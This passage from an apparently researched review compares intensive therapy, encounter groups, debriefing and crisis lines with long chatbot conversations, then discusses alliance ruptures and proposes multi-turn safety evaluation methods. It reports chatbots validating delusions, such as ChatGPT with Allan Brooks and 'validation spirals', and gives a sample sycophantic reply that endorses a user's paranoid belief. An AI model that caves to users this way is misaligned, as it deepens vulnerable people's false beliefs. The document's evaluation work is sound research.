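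An Australian trial tested the two-week course in 12 ordinary clinics. Dell, Sbisa and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of massed v. standard prolonged exposure therapy on PTSD*, gave current and former military personnel ten 90-minute sessions, daily over two weeks or weekly over ten weeks. Twelve weeks after the start, symptom scores had fallen by 14.7 points in the daily group and 13.8 in the weekly group, on the 80-point scale used in Foa's 2022 trial. Three of the 63 people in the daily group dropped out after starting, compared with 12 of the 71 in the weekly group. A two-week course leaves less time for a new posting or a family crisis to interrupt treatment, so the lower dropout doesn't prove that people found daily sessions easier to bear.

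The gains lasted in *Massed v. standard prolonged exposure therapy for PTSD in military personnel* (Dell, Sbisa and colleagues, 2023). A year after the start, average scores were almost identical, at 26.5 for the daily group and 26.8 for the weekly group, and about 53% and 54% respectively no longer had PTSD. However, around 40% of the one-year scores were missing, and the researchers had to estimate them from other data. They also did not invite people who had left treatment to the follow-up assessments, so the measured results exclude anyone the therapy had driven away.

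Ehlers and colleagues (2014) gave PTSD patients up to 18 hours of cognitive therapy over five to seven working days, with a few booster sessions afterwards. Of these patients, 73% recovered, compared with 77% of those who had weekly therapy for three months and 7% of those on a waiting list.

The longest days were in *Massed vs Intensive Outpatient Prolonged Exposure*, a trial with military personnel and veterans in Texas. Both groups had 15 sessions over three weeks, but one group's sessions lasted 90 minutes and the other's lasted a full day. A month after treatment, the two groups had improved by similar amounts. The full-day programme added eight other elements to the exposure, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the extra hours. It is still some evidence that a full day of hard emotional work does not have to harm people.

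#### How the trials kept patients safe

These results apply to therapy with careful screening, supervision and follow-up. Dell and colleagues excluded people with current psychosis, mania, severe alcohol or drug problems, or a high risk of harming themselves or others, though 63% of participants still had a low or medium risk of self-harm at intake. Therapists had four days of training and fortnightly supervision, and an independent expert listened to samples of their recorded sessions. A separate board could stop the trial if patients were coming to harm. The therapists phoned every patient one, three and six weeks after the last session.

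Intensive trauma therapy also involves much less time with a therapist than its name suggests. Ten 90-minute sessions total 15 hours, about as long as Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT on an average day. The patients spent the other 22 hours of each treatment day sleeping, eating, seeing other people and practising what they had learned.

There is less evidence on safety than on symptoms. Juul and colleagues reviewed 19 trials of shorter and longer therapy, including Foa's 2018 trial, the Australian one and Ehlers's. They rated all 19 at high risk of bias and found that only one reported on serious adverse events. The Australian researchers did state that there were no adverse events, but their daily group had only 63 people. In a group that size, there is more than a one-in-four chance of seeing no cases of a complication that affects one patient in 50.

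*Massed prolonged exposure for posttraumatic stress disorder* (Gette, Hien and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial now under way that will test concentrated exposure on people with more complicated problems. The researchers plan to recruit 168 people who have both PTSD and a drug or alcohol disorder and are already in a treatment programme. They still exclude people with unmanaged psychosis or bipolar disorder or a significant current risk of suicide. Patients will have three or four 60-minute sessions a week, and therapists will have supervision twice a week. The researchers chose 60-minute sessions partly because of the trials above and partly because an hour fits more easily into the clinic's day.

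### Marathon encounter groups

In the 1960s the Californian psychologists George Bach and Frederick Stoller ran marathon groups, in which people talked for 24 hours or more with little or no sleep. They expected exhaustion to wear down social defences and bring out more honest feelings. Marathons became part of the encounter movement, which promised personal growth through intense, often confrontational group meetings.

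The best-known study of harm in these groups is *Encounter Groups: First Facts* (1973) by Morton Lieberman, Irvin Yalom and Matthew Miles. They followed just over 200 Stanford students who joined 18 groups with different styles of leadership. Each group met for about 30 hours in total. Several months later, they classed 16 students, about 8% of those who started, as "casualties", meaning that the group had done them lasting psychological harm.

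The study did not compare marathons with shorter meetings, so it can't show that long hours caused the harm. Leadership seems to have mattered a great deal, as casualties were most common with charismatic, intrusive leaders who pushed members to reveal themselves and change quickly. Leaders were also poor at recognising who had been hurt, and the other members were much better at it. Someone who runs an intense conversation may be badly placed to judge its effects, which is a reason not to rely on a chatbot's impression of how a user is doing.

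Yalom and colleagues later tested whether an intense weekend could speed up ordinary therapy. Their 1977 study followed 33 patients in long-term individual therapy who had spent a weekend either in an emotionally arousing group or in a quieter one with meditation and tai chi. After six weeks, patients from the arousing groups had made more progress on some measures. After twelve weeks, there was no detectable difference. With 33 patients, the trial could have missed a modest effect, but the fading benefit resembles what happened after chatbot conversations that people enjoyed in the moment.

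### A single debriefing after trauma

Psychological debriefing shows that even brief contact can do harm. To prevent PTSD, emergency services and hospitals began in the 1980s and 1990s to offer a single session soon after a traumatic event, in which people described what had happened and how they had felt.

Jonathan Bisson and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned hospital patients with burns to a debriefing, usually of less than an hour, or to no debriefing. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed group had worse burns and more distress at the start, which probably explains part of the gap. But Richard Mayou and colleagues (2000) found that three years after road accidents, people with severe early symptoms had mostly recovered if they had no debriefing, while those who had one were still unwell. A Cochrane review led by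 Suzanna Rose (2002) found no evidence that a single individual debriefing prevents PTSD.

Debriefing and prolonged exposure both ask people to describe a trauma in detail, but debriefing was useless or harmful, while prolonged exposure is a leading treatment. Debriefing went to everyone involved in an event, and most of them did not need it. *Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Burback, Brémault-Phillips and colleagues, 2024) notes that most trauma survivors never develop PTSD. Debriefing also took place within days of the event and then stopped. Exposure therapists treat people whose symptoms have persisted, and return to the same memory until it becomes easier to bear. Debriefing may have stirred up the memory without giving people time to come to terms with it, though the trials did not test this explanation.

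A chatbot user who describes an assault in detail may be doing something closer to debriefing than to therapy. Talking for several more hours would not necessarily make it more like therapy, because exposure therapists spread the retelling over days and plan it around a diagnosis.

### Crisis lines

A crisis line is the closest human equivalent of a late-night chatbot session. Callers choose when to call, usually because they are in distress, and nobody has screened them or planned the conversation. But calls are much shorter than the chatbot sessions that cause most concern. The average call to the American 988 line lasts about 15 minutes.

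Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers at the start and end of their calls to eight American crisis centres. Callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. The researchers reached 380 of them again some weeks later, and hopelessness and pain had fallen further. But about 43% of those reached had had suicidal thoughts since the call, and about 3% had attempted suicide. The study had no comparison group because leaving calls unanswered would have been unethical. Without one, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the calls, since people who ring at their worst moment would often feel somewhat better an hour later anyway.

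We can't tell from these results how long a call should be, because comparing long and short calls has the same selection problem as comparing long and short chats. The counsellor's behaviour seems to matter. Brian Mishara and colleagues (2007) listened in on calls at 14 American centres and found that empathy, respect and working together on the problem were associated with better results by the end of the call, while listening alone was not.

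Matthew Spittal and colleagues (2015) found that 2.6% of callers to Lifeline, the Australian crisis service, made 60% of the calls. On average, these frequent callers rang about 56 times as often as other callers. They were more likely to have mental health problems or to be suicidal, so some of them presumably needed continuing care that a crisis line can't provide. The calls may have comforted them without changing the reason they rang.

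The same imbalance could distort chatbot research. An average over all conversations would mostly reflect a few heavy users, while an average over all users would mostly reflect people who used the chatbot once or twice.

Crisis services increasingly phone people back. In a study by Gould and colleagues (2018), nearly 80% of 550 callers who received follow-up calls said the calls had helped keep them from killing themselves. The study relied on callers' own judgement and had no comparison group, but it suggests that the benefit of a crisis call may depend partly on what happens afterwards.

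### Conditions for safe long contact

The helpful examples differed from the harmful ones more consistently in the arrangements around the contact than in the number of hours. Eighteen hours of contact in a week helped people with PTSD, while under an hour may have harmed people with burns.

| Kind of contact | Who takes part | Purpose | How it ends | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week exposure therapy | People with PTSD, after screening for mania, psychosis and high suicide risk | Treat PTSD | At a time agreed beforehand | Phone calls for six weeks |
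| Encounter group | Volunteers, often with little screening | Personal growth | At a set time | Usually none |
| Single debriefing | Anyone involved in the event | Prevent PTSD | After one session | Usually none |
| Crisis call | Anyone who rings | Reduce distress and immediate danger | When caller and counsellor agree, or help arrives | Sometimes a call back |
| Long chatbot session | Anyone with access | Whatever the user raises, which can change | When the user stops | Usually none |

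The comparison is limited because these kinds of contact differ in many other ways and no trial has tested the effect of removing each arrangement separately. Encounter groups had a set finishing time and still harmed some participants, so a planned ending is not enough to prevent harm. Crisis lines don't screen their callers, yet callers generally seem to feel better, perhaps because a trained counsellor keeps to a narrow purpose and can send an ambulance.

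Chatbots usually lack the screening used in the trials and the trained person on a crisis line. We can learn least from the trials about the users who cause the most concern, because researchers excluded people with mania, psychosis or a high risk of suicide before treatment began. Screening at the start would probably have missed Brooks. The Australian researchers reassessed risk during therapy when there was reason to, which is closer to what a long chat would need.

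A chatbot can stray from the purpose of a conversation more easily than a therapist can. Exposure therapists follow a manual, and their supervisors check that they keep to it. The purpose of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT changed more than once without anyone deciding to change it.

A human session also ends partly because the therapist has another client or needs to sleep. A chatbot has no such limit, so a user who is too upset or excited to stop may get no natural break. When the user does stop, the company rarely knows why. A therapist in the Australian trial would have phoned within a week, but when a chatbot user stops replying, usually nobody checks whether they are asleep or in danger.

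## Ruptures and repairs in the working relationship

Besides screening, supervision and follow-up, therapists have to look after their relationship with the client, which can break down in one session and recover in the next. A chatbot has a similar problem whenever an upset person needs to hear something unwelcome.

### The alliance

The psychologist Edward Bordin divided the alliance between client and therapist into three parts: agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them, and a bond of trust. Someone who likes their therapist but sees no point in keeping a thought diary has a good bond but weak agreement on tasks. Researchers usually measure the alliance with questionnaires, using statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other."

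*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies and found a correlation of 0.28 between the alliance and the outcome of face-to-face therapy. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance. The correlation was almost the same in 23 samples of people who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone, so it evidently doesn't depend on client and therapist sharing a room. However, these studies date from 2017 or earlier and don't cover today's chatbots.

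The alliance may not cause the better outcomes, because people who are already improving may rate their therapist more highly. Flückiger and colleagues examined 66 studies that reported the correlation between alliance and outcome both before and after adjusting for factors such as initial severity and early improvement. The adjustment reduced the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22. Studies that follow patients from session to session have also found that changes in a patient's alliance predict later changes in symptoms. This is fairly good evidence that the alliance helps. But researchers can't ethically assign patients to a bad relationship, and something that affects both alliance and symptoms, such as the end of a crisis at home, could still explain part of the link.

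### Withdrawal and confrontation

A rupture is a deterioration in the alliance between client and therapist. They disagree about goals, stop working together on a task, or feel a strain in their bond. Muran and Eubanks (2020), in *The Science of the Therapist Under Pressure*, use the term for slight tensions as well as dramatic breaks.

Muran and Eubanks separate ruptures into withdrawal and confrontation, a distinction Muran developed with Jeremy Safran. In withdrawal, the client moves away from the therapist, or hides a wish or an objection to keep the peace. In confrontation, the client moves against the therapist by complaining, rejecting a suggestion or trying to take control. A client who thinks the therapy homework is useless might stiffly agree that it sounds like a good idea (withdrawal) or call it a waste of time (confrontation). Some ruptures combine the two. Therapists also withdraw,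 for example by becoming passive, and confront, for example by criticising, so Muran and Eubanks see a rupture as something both people create.

Observers code ruptures with the Rupture Resolution Rating System, or 3RS. They check each five-minute segment of a recorded session for seven markers of withdrawal, seven of confrontation and ten repair strategies. The withdrawal markers include silence, very short answers, vague language and excessive deference. Observers also rate from 1 to 5 how much each marker affected the alliance. *Mentalization-based treatment versus bona fide treatment for patients with borderline personality disorder* reports that trained coders can agree closely, with reliability of 0.85–0.98 out of 1. When the coders in *A topological data analysis method for revealing dynamic changes in psychotherapy microprocesses* rated every 30 seconds instead, their reliability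 was only 0.60 for confrontation and 0.50 for withdrawal. Coding a chat one message at a time might also lower reliability.

Ruptures are common in therapy. In one study that Muran and Eubanks describe, about a third of patients and half of therapists reported difficulties in the relationship early in treatment. Across studies, observers have found ruptures in 33% to 100% of sessions. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* notes that observers find more ruptures than researchers who look for drops in patients' own alliance ratings.

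### How a therapist repairs a rupture

In 1996 Safran and Muran set out a model of repair with four stages:

1. The therapist notices the rupture and draws the client's attention to it.
2. Together they explore the client's negative feelings about what happened.
3. If the client steers away from those feelings, the therapist explores what makes them hard to discuss.
4. They work out what the client needed from the therapist.

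Repair with a withdrawn client usually ends with the client asking openly for something. An angry client tends to move from anger to disappointment and then to a more vulnerable wish for care. In practice, repairs often go back and forth between the stages and can take several sessions. An attempt at repair can also cause a new rupture, since a client may hear "I feel some distance between us" as a criticism.

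A therapist can make some simpler repairs, such as clearing up a misunderstanding or changing the task, without discussing the relationship. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* describes accepting at least part of the responsibility as another core strategy.

Timing also matters. In a study of clinical consensus by Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), attempts to change the client, such as pointing out a pattern in their thinking, were rated lower for use during a rupture but received good ratings for later sessions. Yet Muran and Eubanks cite studies in which some cognitive therapists responded to a difficult moment by challenging the client's thoughts even more. This rigidity was associated with worse outcomes and more dropout.

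### Whether repairs improve outcomes

A 2018 meta-analysis by Eubanks, Muran and Safran combined 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found a correlation of 0.29 between repairing ruptures and good outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47). It also appeared as the book chapter *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019).

This result may not be an effect of repair. Clients who are getting better may find it easier to forgive their therapist, and therapists who are good at repairs may also be good at other parts of therapy. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* notes that some studies don't adjust for stable traits such as personality. *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (Drug and Alcohol Findings, 2018) reports that the comparison group included some patients who had no ruptures, so the result doesn't purely compare repaired ruptures with unrepaired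 ones.

Training studies come closer to testing whether repair causes improvement. If it does, clients of therapists who learn to repair ruptures should improve more. Across six studies with 276 trainees, the correlation between training and client improvement was only 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.30, which is compatible with a useful benefit or with none. Training may also not change therapists' behaviour as intended. In an American study of 16 experienced therapists, a programme meant to help them handle hostile patients made the therapists more hostile.

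Ruptures are associated with worse outcomes. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.21 in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, the first meta-analysis of this link, but it included just four studies and 301 clients. Twelve of its 18 results came from one study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. In that study, more ruptures in session 3 were associated with less improvement in relationships, but more ruptures in session 15 were associated with greater improvement. The pattern did not hold for symptoms, but it is a reason not to treat every rupture as a failure. The meta-analysis did not examine whether the therapists had repaired the ruptures.

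### Three replies to a hurt user

Suppose Tom has spent two hours telling a chatbot that his former colleagues are sending him coded threats in their LinkedIn posts. The chatbot replies that the posts look like ordinary work news. Tom writes that he thought the chatbot was the only one on his side, and tells it to forget he mentioned the posts. He is complaining about the chatbot and trying to drop the subject, so the rupture involves both confrontation and withdrawal.

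The chatbot could give in and say, "You're right, and I'm sorry. You know these people, and the pattern you've spotted is real." It would then have abandoned its view without any new evidence, though the transcript might look like a successful reconciliation because Tom calms down and the conversation becomes friendly again. A therapist who gave in like this would be withdrawing, much like the client who agrees to useless homework. Giving in also leaves Tom more certain of the threat, and the chatbot may not correct itself later. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected itself in only 10% of Anthropic's sycophancy replays.

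The chatbot could instead repeat itself coldly: "As stated, there is no evidence of coded messages. Please contact a mental health professional." The facts and advice may be right, but the reply ignores that Tom has just said he feels alone. The chatbot would be acting like the therapists who respond to strain by pressing their technique harder. Tom may well close the app or look for a chatbot that agrees with him.

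Or the chatbot could acknowledge the hurt and keep its view: "You told me something frightening and I went straight to arguing. I'm sorry that left you feeling alone with it. I still don't see a code in those posts. What was the worst part of reading my answer?" Tom might say that everyone has started treating him as if he were mad. They could then agree on a task, such as deciding who he could stay with tonight. The alliance can recover without Tom accepting that the posts are harmless, because it requires agreement on goals and tasks, not on every belief.

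Only the reply in which the assistant acknowledges the hurt and keeps its view starts a repair. If Tom answers "fine, whatever", the rupture continues. A judge model that grades a single reply can therefore detect an attempt at repair but not whether it worked.

If Tom had pasted in a post that threatened him by name, the chatbot should have changed its mind. In the example, the only new information was that he was hurt, so changing its view would be appeasement.

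### When nothing goes wrong for hours

A long conversation without a rupture may be a sign of a good alliance if the person wanted company or help with a letter and there was nothing to disagree about. But if someone has described a delusion for three hours and the conversation has stayed warm throughout, the more likely explanation is that the chatbot never challenged it.

Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT shows that one part of an alliance can be strong while another fails. He seems to have felt a strong bond with the chatbot. But one of his goals was to find out whether his discoveries were real, and ChatGPT failed at that task every time he asked. He might have given it excellent scores on a questionnaire about trust and respect until he learned that the discoveries weren't real.

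*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar pattern with hopelessness. A simulated user talked to three small open-source mental health chatbots, and a search program chose the user's next move, such as seeking validation or revealing a crisis. The chatbots often responded to each expression of despair only with sympathy. By turns 12–15, the user was more hopeless than at the start, although each reply sounded kind on its own. Of the 67 distinct ways in which conversations went wrong, 19 were such "validation spirals" and only 6 were alliance ruptures.

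The search program's scoring gave twice as much credit for finding a validation spiral as for finding a rupture, so the ratio doesn't show that excessive validation is three times as common as rupture. The study is better evidence that a conversation can go badly without any visible strain.

### Studies of ruptures with chatbots

People report bonds with chatbots, though a bond is only one part of an alliance. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 diary study of Woebot and Wysa, two mental health apps, in which 18 of 24 users said they had formed a bond.

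Two studies from late 2026 examined rupture and repair directly. For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a chatbot, each containing one or two ruptures from the 3RS manual. They asked ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 to identify each rupture and write the next reply. Twenty-two mental health professionals and trainees did the same task for seven conversations each, then rated the models' replies.

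| | Right broad category of rupture (out of 6) | Exact marker (out of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 95% |
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 100% | 90% |
| Human experts | 73% | 56% |

The models did not necessarily understand the users better than the experts did, because the researchers had built the conversations from the manual and the "right" answer was the marker they had written in. Experts who knew the manual's concepts well also scored higher than those who didn't (80% against 64% for the broad category). Many of the others' answers raised reasonable doubts, such as one expert's point that short replies may just be how a person writes. In one conversation, all seven experts saw a withdrawn user where the researchers had intended a defensive one, which suggests that the two kinds of rupture can be hard to tell apart in a few lines of text.

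The experts gave the models' repairs an average of 2.99 out of 5. They often liked the opening, in which the model acknowledged the problem, but thought the model moved on to solutions too quickly or assumed feelings the user hadn't expressed. Several found the replies scripted. The experts disagreed about how much a chatbot should agree with an upset user. One thought agreement gave needed validation, while another said it "doesn't challenge thinking".

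There is no human score to compare with the 2.99, because the experts described their own repairs aloud and nobody rated them. The models also had to choose one strategy and write one reply, whereas the experts could combine several strategies. A single reply gave the models little room to show the patience that the experts found missing.

In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) let repairs develop over several turns. Their system, ALLY, simulates both client and counsellor with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The client has a hidden alliance state, which worsens when the counsellor does something that this client fears. The counsellor sees only the conversation and has to work out from it when something is wrong.

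In one session, Marcus, who is afraid of going to the cinema alone, gives shorter and shorter answers as the counsellor presses for his exact thoughts. The counsellor points out the change and asks how that part of the conversation felt. Marcus says he felt pushed to come up with details. The counsellor admits to having kept asking, and Marcus suggests that it should be all right to be unsure. They return to the exercise, but he can now describe the fear roughly.

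Across 228 sessions, the counsellor detected 57 of 59 major ruptures and 95 of 117 minor ones within two turns, with few false alarms. Without the ability to repair ruptures, its counselling was rated lower by a judge model, at 4.22 out of 6 instead of 4.84. Clients mostly objected to how the counsellor did something (75 cases) rather than to the task itself (17), so a model may often be able to keep raising a difficult subject if it changes its approach.

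These detection rates are probably much higher than they would be with real people. The simulated clients show strain through markers the system assigns from the 3RS, and Chai and colleagues warn that real ruptures may be subtler. The researchers also wrote the rules for returning the hidden state to normal, so a rupture counts as resolved when the counsellor satisfies those rules. Twenty licensed therapists gave the ruptures and repairs fairly good average ratings, between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5.

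The study also found that strains in the relationship were much rarer in five older collections of synthetic counselling. The judge identified a strain in 124 of ALLY's 228 sessions, but in no more than 18 sessions from any of the older collections, most of which had the same number of sessions. Training a chatbot mainly on those collections would give it few examples of a counsellor recovering from a mistake.

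### Refusals, banners, model switches and silence

The definition of a rupture is harder to apply when the product changes something mid-conversation or the user stops typing.

Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out of the room. That fits the definition of a rupture if the chatbot has been working with the user and suddenly stops. But refusing one task doesn't have to damage the rest of the alliance. If someone asks for a method of suicide, the chatbot can decline and still talk about what happened that evening. An expert in Lee's study praised a reply for stating both what the chatbot could and couldn't do. Ending the session is a more serious break because it leaves no chance for repair.

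A crisis banner, a box with a helpline number, causes a rupture if the user feels that the chatbot is getting rid of them, but not if they find it useful. The evidence would be in their next few messages. If the app displays the banner without adding it to the model's context, nothing in that context will show why the user has suddenly turned cold.

When a chat switches to another model partway through, the new model can still read the user's goals and tasks, but its tone may be noticeably different, which can disrupt the bond. Users who think of the assistant as one continuous character may feel that a friend has been replaced. The switch could also help if the old model had been encouraging a delusion. The new model could take responsibility for the earlier replies, as the safer models did with "Lee", but that would be slightly misleading because it didn't write them. It could instead just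 say that they were wrong.

Silence is a withdrawal marker in the 3RS, and *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy* links withdrawal to longer pauses in speech. A therapist can see whether a silent client is crying or thinking, but a chat doesn't show whether a silent user is hurt, asleep, talking to a friend or in danger. An eight-hour gap after midnight could be a good sign, because the user may have slept. Coders should therefore record silence as unknown unless the messages before or after explain it.

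### Whether a chatbot can be party to an alliance

Chandra and colleagues argue that chatbots have no genuine capacity for repair and should help the user reach a person after a serious rupture. One reason to agree is that a therapist who admits a mistake takes a risk, since they may feel hurt, lose the client or face a complaint. Muran and Eubanks also want therapists to pay attention to their own feelings during a rupture. A chatbot can make the same apology without risk, and may have no feelings to pay attention to. On this view, a user can feel a bond with a chatbot, but there is no one there to share it.

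One argument for calling a user's relationship with a chatbot an alliance is that researchers usually measure alliances by asking the client, whose answers help to predict the outcome whatever the therapist privately feels. The same questions make sense for a user and a chatbot if they settle on a goal, work towards it and recover from a disagreement. Having a personal stake can even hinder a therapist. In the 1970s Hans Strupp's team found that therapists tended to respond coldly to hostile patients, and saw no case in which a therapist dealt with the hostility successfully. A chatbot has no pride to defend, but it can still sound defensive, as the cold reply to Tom shows.

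Researchers can measure the user's side of the relationship without settling whether the chatbot has a side of its own. The chatbot's lack of any stake in the relationship matters much more to someone deciding how far to rely on it than to a researcher. A therapist who handles a rupture badly may have to answer to a supervisor or a professional body, but only the developer can answer for a chatbot that does the same, and the developer may not know that it happened.

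## How to evaluate long conversations with vulnerable users

Most safety tests grade the last reply in a short conversation. Morrin and colleagues compare this to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice. Their 2026 viewpoint in *JMIR Mental Health* proposes four changes:

- grade the whole dialogue instead of its last reply
- report what happens turn by turn
- check short tests against long, realistic conversations
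- measure the person as well as the text

Many multi-turn tests stop after five turns, which keeps them cheap and easy to grade, but harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Developers' own tests are also much shorter than that. According to Morrin and colleagues, OpenAI's published self-harm curve covered 40 turns, and Anthropic's multi-turn tests seem to have used 15. Medical schools test trainee doctors better, by having them interview a trained actor for dozens of turns while an examiner assesses the whole interview.

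Turn-by-turn reports would show when the user starts to sound more certain, whether the chatbot corrects a contradiction when challenged, and how long it keeps giving safety advice. Morrin and colleagues also warn against relying on a fixed set of prompts. Once developers train on a published test, a model's score can rise even if it treats new users no better, so testers need to keep some conversations secret and replace them regularly.

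### What a transcript cannot show

The message "I finally know what I have to do" could come from someone who has calmly decided to leave a job or from someone who has not slept for three days. Morrin and colleagues would want to know whether the person is settled or agitated, and whether their thinking is flexible or rigid. How ill a person sounds is a poor guide to danger, since someone with disorganised thoughts that seem cut off from reality may pose no risk to anyone.

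A judge model can assess whether a reply suited what the user had disclosed, but not whether the user felt better, went to bed or became more convinced of a delusion. Measuring those outcomes requires studies of people as well as tests of the model.

### A protocol for testing the model

#### Choosing the lengths

Tests should cover the range of conversation lengths seen in real use. In the chat histories of people who reported harm, the median conversation had about seven turns, but over half of the people had at least one conversation of more than 1,000 messages. Both lengths need testing, because the very long conversations cause the most concern but an assistant can also fail on the first evening of use.

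Developers could use their own records to choose which conversation lengths to test, for example the points by which 50%, 90% and 99% of emotionally intense conversations have ended. They should count turns as well as conversations. If 99 conversations last 10 turns and one lasts 1,000, the long one is only 1% of the conversations but contains about half the turns.

Some tests should continue across several threads, with the product's memory switched on and overnight gaps included. Otherwise, testing would leave out much of what happened to users such as Allan Brooks.

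#### Sending the same message at several depths

The basic test for drift is to send the same message, or probe, in a fresh chat and at several turns of a long one, such as 10, 50 and 200. The probe has to make sense at any point in a conversation, as "I haven't slept since Sunday and I've stopped taking my tablets" does.

A probe left in the conversation would affect everything after it. To avoid this, testers can save the conversation at turn 50, send the probe, grade the reply, and then continue from the saved version.

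Running the probe after several versions of the earlier conversation, all the same length, would help identify which part of it affected the result. Comparing the probe with a fresh chat alone would show only that the earlier conversation mattered.

| Conversation before the probe | What the comparison helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| None | The starting point for all the others |
| Everyday questions about recipes and travel | The effect of length |
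| Emotional talk with no delusion or danger | The effect of emotional content |
| The full troubled conversation | The combined effect of everything in it |
| The same troubled messages from the user, with sober replies in place of the original ones | The effect of the model's own earlier replies |

A model's reply to the same message can change over a long conversation without getting worse. After 200 turns of increasingly grandiose messages, a model should take a report of three sleepless nights more seriously than it would in a fresh chat. Clinicians could set a minimum standard for replies at any conversation length, such as asking about the tablets and not promising that the user will be fine. They could then add how a good reply should use the longer history.

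The order of disclosures matters too. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 American therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past attempt, one per message in a random order. The therapists worded each disclosure themselves and graded the reply before sending the next. Across 829 replies, the open-source model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further discussion as the disclosures accumulated.

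The order of the disclosures varied, so the decline could not simply come from the most serious one always coming last. But every message added a risk factor, so length and accumulated risk rose together. Adding ordinary messages between the disclosures would help separate the effects of the two. The five clients also covered only five of the 5,040 possible orders.

Tests should include indirect signs of danger. Chandra and colleagues found that three mental health chatbots passed tests with direct statements of crisis but failed when suicidal thoughts emerged indirectly over several turns.

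#### Repeating each test

A model can answer the same message differently each time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers collected 20 answers to each harmful request from the small model Llama 3.1 8B. When answers were classified by whether the model refused, a single answer matched the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to run each probe at least three times at each depth, and many more times to detect rare but serious failures.

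#### Continuing after the first failure

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, testers should let a conversation continue after the first breach, because what follows can change which model looks safer.

Suppose model A tells a user at turn 10 that his colleagues are definitely sending him coded threats, then corrects itself at turn 11 and makes no further mistakes in the 100-turn conversation. Model B first endorses the same belief at turn 40 and keeps doing so through turn 100. Model B scores better on time to breach because its first breach came four times as late, even though it spent 61 turns in breach and model A spent only one.

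Coders could score recovery by how many turns passed before the model corrected an error, whether it admitted the error or just changed the subject, and whether it maintained the correction through the next ten turns of pressure from the user. They could also note any rupture with the user and whether the model repaired it without giving in.

Evaluators need to count some failures separately. If a model gives instructions for suicide, an apology in the next turn doesn't remove the danger, and averaging that reply with 99 good ones would hide the failure.

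### Estimating risk turn by turn

Conversations end at different times, which makes it hard to calculate how often they fail. Suppose a team follows 100 conversations. Ten have their first breach in turns 1–50, and 20 others end at turn 50 without one. Of the remaining 70, 14 have their first breach in turns 51–100.

Dividing the 24 breaches by all 100 conversations gives a rate of 24%, which understates the risk of long conversations. Twenty of the conversations ended before turn 51, and this calculation counts them as safe for the next 50 turns.

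Time-to-event analysis, also called survival analysis, deals with this by calculating the risk in each stretch only for the conversations that were still going.

| Turns | Conversations at risk | First breaches | Risk in this stretch | Estimated share without a breach by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 51–100 | 70 | 14 | 20% | 72% |

The last figure is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%, so the estimated risk by turn 100 is 28%. In effect, this calculation assumes that 20% of the 20 conversations that stopped would also have had a breach, which adds 4 breaches to the 24. Therapy researchers use the same calculation to estimate how many patients improve by a given session.

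Of all the conversations people started, 24% had a breach. An estimated 28% would have had one if everyone had continued to turn 100, and this is the better figure for judging how safe the model is in a long conversation.

#### When people stop for a reason

*Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers by Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), would call a conversation that ends before any breach "censored". Survival analysis assumes that users who leave, like people who quit therapy, would have had the same future risk as those who stay. That often won't be true of a chat, since a user may stop because they feel better, because a cold reply hurt them, or because they are in danger.

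Without that assumption, the risk by turn 100 in the example could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 20 conversations would have failed, to 44%, if all of them would have.

*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* recommends considering a remedy that gives extra weight to conversations that continued but resembled those that stopped. Suppose 30 of the 90 conversations without a breach at turn 50 involved agitated users and 60 involved calm ones. Ten conversations in each group then stop, leaving 20 with agitated users and 50 with calm ones. Each remaining conversation counts as 1.5 if the user is agitated and 1.2 if the user is calm. If 9 of the agitated users' conversations and 5 of the calm users' later have a breach, the weighted number of breaches is 9 × 1.5 + 5 × 1.2, or 19.5. Adding the 10 conversations that had a breach by turn 50 gives 29.5 out of the original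 100, a risk of 29.5%.

The correction works only if the researchers measured whatever made people stop. With simulated users, it is simpler to fix the stopping points before the test begins.

#### Drift, selection or chance

In the example, the risk doubled from 10% in the first 50 turns to 20% in the next 50. Drift could explain this if the earlier text made the model's replies worse. The users' messages may also have become harder to answer. Or the 20 people who left may have been the least likely to receive a bad reply, leaving a group at higher risk.

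Selection can explain only part of the difference, though. If each conversation's risk stays constant, the 70 conversations that reach the second stretch should produce no more breaches than the larger group did in the first. The expected number is therefore at most 10 (14%), compared with the 14 observed (20%). The remaining difference could still be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 70 runs from about 12% to 31%. Probes at different depths would test drift much better than this comparison does.

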